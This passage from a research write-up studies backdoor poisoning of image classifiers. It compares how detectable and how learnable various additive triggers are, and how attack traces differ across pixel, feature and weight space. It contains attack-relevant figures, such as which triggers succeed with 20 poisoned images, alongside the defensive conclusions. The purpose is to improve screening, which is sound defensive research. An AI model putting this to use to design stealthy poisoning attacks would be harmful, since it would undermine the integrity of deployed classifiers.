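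The conclusion would be safer if networks could learn only triggers that a matched filter detects easily. Yang and colleagues tested several patterns with the same 20 poisoned images and the same limit of 10 levels, so their results allow a rough check of this. The indexes in the table are calculations that assume perfectly correlated channels, power that falls as the inverse square of frequency, a $\sigma$ of 10 at the checkerboard's frequency, and six cycles for the sine wave.

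| Pattern | Calculated index | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel checkerboard | 32 | 95.7% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 23 | 84.0% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 23 | 58.4% |
| Random +1s and −1s | 18 | 4.2% |
| Checkerboard of 2×2 squares | 16 | 33.9% |
| Sine wave | 6 | 0.4% |

The patterns with the highest indexes were generally the easiest to learn, which supports the argument for attacks with very few poisoned images. The random pattern is an exception, because the network hardly learned it even though its index is higher than that of the coarse checkerboard. This may be because training usually includes random shifts and flips, which scramble a random pattern but leave a regular one recognisable. If so, triggers that work with few images will tend to be simple and regular, and a screener could include many of them in a library.

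Another of Yang and colleagues' patterns shows that a classifier may fail to learn a trigger even when the trigger is easy to detect. They estimated $\Sigma$ from all 50,000 clean images and searched for the best pattern, letting it differ between colour channels. If the search came close to the optimum, a matched filter should find this pattern at least as easily as the checkerboard, but the attack succeeded only 10.2% of the time. A similar search that required the same pattern in all three channels gave a trigger that succeeded 93.5% of the time.

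Learnability also depends on the network. The same 20 images with the pixel checkerboard gave a success rate of 98.8% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 35.8% on a small vision transformer. The trigger's index was the same in both cases, so no single index value can separate triggers that networks learn from those they don't.

High detectability is not necessary either if the attacker can poison many images. LFBA's calculated index was only 0.86, but the network had 2,500 examples to learn from. The screener has the same examples, and averaging them gives a shift of 25 standard errors. With only 20 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, even a shift of 5 standard errors would require an index of about 18 in each image. An attacker who uses a fixed additive trigger may therefore have to choose between a strong trigger in a few images and a weak one in many. A screener can look for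 strong triggers in single images and for weak ones in class averages. This trade-off appears in a few experiments and calculations, but no theorem guarantees it.

The trade-off also doesn't cover triggers that vary with the image, such as a constant shift in phase. For these, the argument shows only that some test exists, and the screener still has to find it.

### Stealth in one space and exposure in another

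The checkerboard was hard to find in a network's features but should be easy to find in the image's spectrum. In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues published a wider comparison that found similar contrasts. They measured the traces of ten attacks in three "spaces": the pixels, the features the network calculates, and the network's weights and channels. The comparison covered 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate.

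They calculated rank correlations to see whether different measures ranked the attacks in the same order. A correlation of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two pixel measures | 0.69 |
| Two feature measures | 0.61 |
| Two weight measures | 0.50 |
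| Pixels and features | −0.09 |
| Pixels and weights | −0.28 |
| Features and weights | 0.42 |

The size of an attack's pixel changes was almost unrelated to how well it was hidden in the features, and attacks that changed the pixels less tended to leave slightly larger traces in the weights. BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels, left the smallest trace in the pixels. Adap-Patch, designed to resemble clean images in feature space, left the smallest trace in the features, and Grond, designed to leave little trace in the weights, left the smallest there. Grond was also the most balanced across the three spaces, but in its worst space its trace was still near the 42nd percentile.

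Part of the agreement between features and weights may come from failed attacks, since a trigger the network never learned leaves little trace in either. When Tajalli and colleagues excluded attacks with a success rate below 60%, the correlation between features and weights, pooled across all datasets, fell from 0.35 to 0.29. The best-hidden attack in each space stayed the same, although only two successful configurations of Adap-Patch remained.

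The study indirectly supports spectral screening. A trigger optimised to evade feature-based detectors is not necessarily hidden in the image, so a screener gains by using both spectral and feature-based tests. Tajalli and colleagues also found that defences tended to work best against attacks that leave large traces in the space the defence examines.

However, none of their ten pixel measures compares the change with the natural variation of clean images. PSNR gives the checkerboard and a low-frequency wave of equal energy the same score, but a matched filter might detect the checkerboard almost every time and the wave almost never. The detectability index would be easy to add for fixed triggers, because it requires only the trigger's average change to an image and the covariance of clean images.
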